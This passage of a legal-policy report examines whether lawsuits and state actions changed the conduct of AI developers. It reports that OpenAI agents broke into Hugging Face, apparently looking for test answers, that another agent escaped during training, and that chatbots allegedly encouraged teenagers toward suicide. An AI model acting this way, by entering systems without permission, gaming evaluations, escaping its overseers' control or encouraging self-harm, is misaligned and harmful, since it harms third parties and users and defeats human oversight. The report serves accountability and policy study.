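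The European Commission proposed the other directive, on AI liability, in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. Kierans and colleagues write that the proposal was abandoned in early 2025, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the Commission's decision.

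Claims outside the product directive therefore still depend on the laws of 27 countries. If an escaped AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family might be able to use the new rules on evidence against the developer. The hospital could not use those rules to recover the cost of its computers and would have to sue under its own country's ordinary law.

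## Lawsuits against AI developers and what changed afterwards

American families and state officials have sued AI developers under general laws on negligence, defective products and deception, and some developers changed their products soon afterwards. These changes can have other causes, such as press reports or a pending bill. The order of events rules out some of these explanations, and comparing what the plaintiffs asked for with what the company did also helps identify the cause.

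### Character.AI and its limits for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In February 2024 one of its users, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October 2024, alleging that the chatbots had made him emotionally dependent on them and that the company had done too little to protect him. The same day, Character.AI announced new protections, including less suggestive content for minors and a reminder after an hour of use. The company can't have built these in a day, so it must have started work before the suit, though it may have known that a suit or a news story was coming.

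Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024, and within days the company announced a more restricted model for teenagers and promised parental controls. The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, when the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November.

By then the company was under pressure from courts, regulators and legislators. A judge had let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May, and more families had sued in September. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from several chatbot companies. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement two senators had proposed banning them for minors. Character.AI itself cited news reports and questions from regulators.

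The company had kept open-ended chat for teenagers for a year after the first suit, so that suit alone was evidently not enough. The case that legal and political pressure together caused the ban is moderately good, but the case for any single lawsuit is weak. Meta's behaviour supports this view. In August 2025, after Reuters had published some of its internal rules and a senator had opened an inquiry, Meta began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. It did so without a wrongful-death suit like Garcia's.

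In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* suggested that other states could adapt Kentucky's arguments to their own consumer protection and privacy laws.

### OpenAI's parental controls

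Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. On the day of the suit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would introduce parental controls, which it released on 29 September. The controls let parents link their account to their child's, set hours when the child could not use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if OpenAI detected signs of acute distress.

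State officials were pressing OpenAI at the same time. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 44 other attorneys general warned OpenAI and 11 other companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that Bonta and Delaware's attorney general then met OpenAI and wrote to its board, pointing out that its restructuring was subject to their review. Bonta also supported a bill that would have allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and let parents sue. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October, but OpenAI could not have known in September that he would.

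There is fairly strong evidence that the Raines' suit led OpenAI to introduce parental controls sooner. OpenAI promised them on the day of the suit, more than four months after Adam's death, and the Raines had asked the court to order them. The suit also exposed that his parents did not know what he was telling ChatGPT, a problem the alerts address. But most people learned of his death from the suit. OpenAI may have been more worried about the headlines, or about losing Bonta's consent to its restructuring, than about paying damages. The evidence that the prospect of damages changed its behaviour is therefore weak.

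Private plaintiffs have brought many more cases since. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued in December 2025 over a murder-suicide, and the National Law Review reports that the family of a victim of the 2025 Florida State University shooting has also sued. In an April 2026 case, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had worsened her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI had not acted on her report of abuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had not yet offered a settlement or concluded any significant case.

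OpenAI also changed a safety policy before a government sued it over the issue. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged attacker in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in 2025 but had not told the police. Canadian regulators called for changes, and OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. By November, British Columbia had sued OpenAI over the shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That lawsuit can't have caused the earlier policy change, although OpenAI may have expected to be sued.

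### Grok and the letter to xAI

In late 2025 people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images, many of them openly on Musk's social network, X. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January 2026 and two days later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a demand backed by the threat of a lawsuit. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), he told the company to stop creating or helping to create these images, cited state criminal and civil laws, and gave it five days to confirm what steps it was taking.

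The main restrictions on Grok came before the letter. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying users. On 14 January, it said Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

California's letter of 16 January can't have caused either step. The investigation might have influenced the second, which X announced the same day, but by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator had opened its own investigation, and newspapers had been reporting on the images for weeks. X limited some features according to what was illegal in each country, which is fairly strong evidence that government pressure as a whole changed Grok.

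The restrictions were also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January still obtained sexualised images of people they had described as not consenting. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI asking it to do more. The letter may have discouraged xAI from reversing the earlier restrictions, but there is no good way to check.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hundreds of AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They ran on several OpenAI models with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The company found that the agents had reached five datasets and no other customer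 content.

The main events, including some that California alleges and no court has yet confirmed, were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **9–13 July** | OpenAI's agents carry out the attack |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| **21 July** | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| **By 4 August** | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| **7 and 18 August** | OpenAI announces stricter controls on Astra and stronger monitoring |
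| **26 August** | OpenAI describes further safeguards |
| **September** | California announces a formal investigation and serves a subpoena |
| **20 September** | Another OpenAI agent allegedly escapes during training |
| **25 September** | OpenAI announces that it has paused training of its most capable models |
| **28 September** | Florida asks a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models |
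| **16 November** | California sues |

On 26 August, OpenAI said it was moving tests into more isolated environments, restricting their internet access, tightening control of its model weights and increasing monitoring. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was also spending more on stopping misbehaving agents quickly. No one had yet sued over the incident when OpenAI announced these changes, but it already had reason to expect a suit. State attorneys general had sent it a letter at the beginning of August (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they told OpenAI to keep all relevant documents, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it could show that such testing was safe. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) also issued a subpoena about the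 incident that month.

Even so, the case that legal pressure caused the August safeguards is weak. OpenAI had other strong reasons to act. Its agents had attacked another company, which noticed before OpenAI did, and California alleges that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. If OpenAI couldn't contain its agents, it risked losing its own secrets. The threat of lawsuits may have made OpenAI act faster or do more, but we can't tell from the dates by how much.

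The September escape gives some evidence of whether the new safeguards worked. In July, according to California, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In September, it allegedly noticed within minutes that an agent had reached an outside chatbot. But the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape but was still slow to stop one.

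*Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI announced its September training pause three days before Florida's request, so the request did not cause the pause. California's investigation might have contributed, but the new escape is a simpler explanation.

The evidence that legal pressure affected what the public learned is stronger than the evidence that it caused any of the product changes. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but it had told the attorney general's office that there had been more than 80. The public learned the higher number because officials had asked for it and put it in their complaint. OpenAI was still reviewing its records and might have published the figure later, but there is no obvious other reason why the public learned it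 in November.

### California's claims

California sued the OpenAI Foundation (the charity) and OpenAI Group PBC (the company). The complaint contains two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can use it to protect the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

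The other claim is public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as filling a neighbourhood with factory smoke. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone who relies on internet-connected computers, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing. OpenAI could answer that the Hugging Face break-in did limited damage to one company, and that most of the alleged danger to the public lies in the future. Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. California judges accepted a public nuisance claim against former makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one in 2021 against a company that sold opioids.

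Neither claim is brought under SB 53 or the OpenAI memorandum. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions neither in its opening summary, although the summary accuses OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies". SB 53 could still matter, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the attorney general rely on violations of other laws. But because Bonta is using older, broader laws, he does not have to prove that the break-in met SB 53's narrow definition of a safety incident.

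Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, give up any profits from the misconduct, return money or property it obtained unfairly, and pay civil penalties. The required changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had already promised both, but an order would prevent it from dropping them later without the court's permission.

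OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had worked to understand and correct its models' behaviour, strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. He also denied that OpenAI had obstructed the investigation, saying it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

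The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have also reported that their models broke into outside systems. But it is not a defence to the claims, and Bonta may sue others later. He said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

By early December, no ruling had been reported on any of California's allegations. The case was less than three weeks old, so it was too early to look for its effects on OpenAI's conduct. Any later changes could also have other causes. Before the suit, Newsom signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

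### What counts as one violation

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which sounds trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total depends on what the court counts as one violation. Here are three possibilities, the last with an invented number of readers:

| One violation for each | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control over agents** | 80 | $400,000 |
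| **Agent in the Hugging Face attack** | 700 | $3.5 million |
| **Person who read a misleading safety claim** | 1 million | $5 billion |

Courts decide how to count violations, and their method has sometimes produced large penalties. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California judges counted individual brochures and other communications as violations. At $1,250 per violation, the penalty was about $302 million after an appeal. A court could count OpenAI's statements about safety in a similar way, but it would have to decide which statements were misleading and how many times the company made them. It could also reject a total that was out of proportion to the misconduct.

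This makes the expected penalty very hard to estimate. If the court counts incidents, the $400,000 penalty would be far less than OpenAI spends on monitoring its models, and a court order would matter much more than the money. If it counts readers, the case could threaten the company's finances. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation equals 400 violations by one defendant at $2,500 each under the older law, so breaking the older law may be more expensive if a false statement reaches many people.

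A copyright case against Anthropic shows how a fixed sum for each violation can lead to a very large payment. Authors sued the company in August 2024 because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. American copyright law provides for statutory damages, usually between $750 and $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The authors therefore did not have to prove how much money each of them had lost. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, for which the possible range was:

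480,000 × $750 = $360 million

480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and to destroy the pirated files. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated ones. Going to trial on that remaining claim was too risky for Anthropic, because even a small chance of a $72 billion award justified a large settlement.

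The case also provides unusually direct evidence that fear of liability changed a developer's conduct. Before the authors sued, Anthropic had started buying and scanning printed books, and the judge cited evidence that legal concerns had made the company less keen on training with pirated copies.

Victims of an escaped AI agent usually have no comparable right to a fixed sum. They would have to prove their loss, which for many businesses would be smaller than the lawyers' bill. If legislators set an amount for each computer system that a developer's agents entered without permission, developers would have a much stronger financial reason to contain their agents. But a fixed sum may bear little relation to the harm, so a developer whose agents accessed a million public web pages without permission might owe more than one whose agents shut down a hospital.

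### How safety claims become deception claims

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. The case is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. It began after prosecutors read the chat logs of the accused gunman in the Florida State University shooting. Florida also opened a criminal investigation over the shooting. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

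Florida's law on deceptive practices covers statements and omissions that are likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. To bring a claim over OpenAI's safety statements, the state has to identify what the company told the public, show that the truth was different, and persuade the court that a reasonable consumer could have been misled. If the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, the violation is wilful and the penalty can be up to $10,000.

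The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes a page on which OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission", as well as the company's assurances to parents. The state alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could give dangerous advice and had not tested it properly. Its main example is GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that the company's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation, and that employees were dismayed that the new process was treated as an afterthought.

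If Florida can prove this, OpenAI's voluntary framework will have helped the state win, even though no law required the company to follow it. The state can argue that consumers reasonably believed OpenAI tested its models carefully because the company told them it did, and can use the framework to show what careful testing meant.

OpenAI's claim that safety is core to its mission may be too vague to support the case on its own, because American courts often treat general boasts as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no sensible consumer would take literally. Specific claims are riskier for the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and a court can compare that claim with monitoring records from July.

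On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). Each filed in its own state court and alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

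Separate lawsuits make it harder for OpenAI to end the litigation with one victory, because a ruling in Iowa does not bind a judge in Arizona. They could also lead courts to give the company conflicting orders. OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back.

Florida has since tried to use its consumer case to control how OpenAI develops models. In September it asked the court to bar the company, while the case continues, from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the order would also stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting how safe it is. No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if the state wins, the order may not reach OpenAI's development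 work, because the law Florida relies on provides for orders that apply within the state and the company is based in California.

### Side effects of lawsuits

Florida supported its September request with warnings from OpenAI's leaders. Paul Christiano had described a meaningful risk of losing control of AI, and Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could control them. Executives may say less in public if such statements are quoted against them, and lawyers would have good reason to advise this. A developer might also stop publishing details of its safety testing, since general claims are harder to prove false.

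AI developers can also face legal risk for saying too little about dangers. Florida is suing OpenAI both for making false claims about safety and for failing to warn people about dangers, so a company that stopped talking about risks to avoid making false claims might still lose for failing to warn. A developer's safest course would be to give accurate warnings and make only claims it could support.

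The evidence on disclosure is mixed so far. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI published 27 of more than 80 incidents. This would be expected if lawyers were limiting what it published, but staff may instead not have finished checking the rest, or may have thought them too minor to report. OpenAI published many incident reports after Florida sued it and other states began investigating, and there is no direct evidence that it would have published more without the lawsuit and investigations.

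Lawsuits also direct attention to harms with identifiable victims. A grieving family can describe what a chatbot told their child and ask for parental controls. Nobody can sue in the same way over a bioweapon that does not yet exist, or over poorly protected model weights that have not been stolen. Most of the cases against OpenAI and Character.AI concern conversations with users, and so do the clearest product changes. These changes may protect many teenagers, but they do little about the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. California's suit is unusual because Bonta wants to prevent future attacks on power grids and hospitals, although he sued only after agents had broken into real systems.

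Many lawsuits end before a court decides what the law requires. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined, at that early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, and let her product liability claims continue. The case settled before a trial or appeal could test those points. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it. Because the settlement terms are secret, other developers can't tell how much Character.AI paid or whether it promised any changes.

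Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's suit might produce a fuller account of what happened, because the state can demand documents and testimony before trial. An early settlement could end that process. But a settlement with a state doesn't have to be secret. Bonta could ask for a court-enforceable one that requires OpenAI to publish what went wrong. Other developers could then learn from OpenAI's mistakes, even though the agreement would not bind them.
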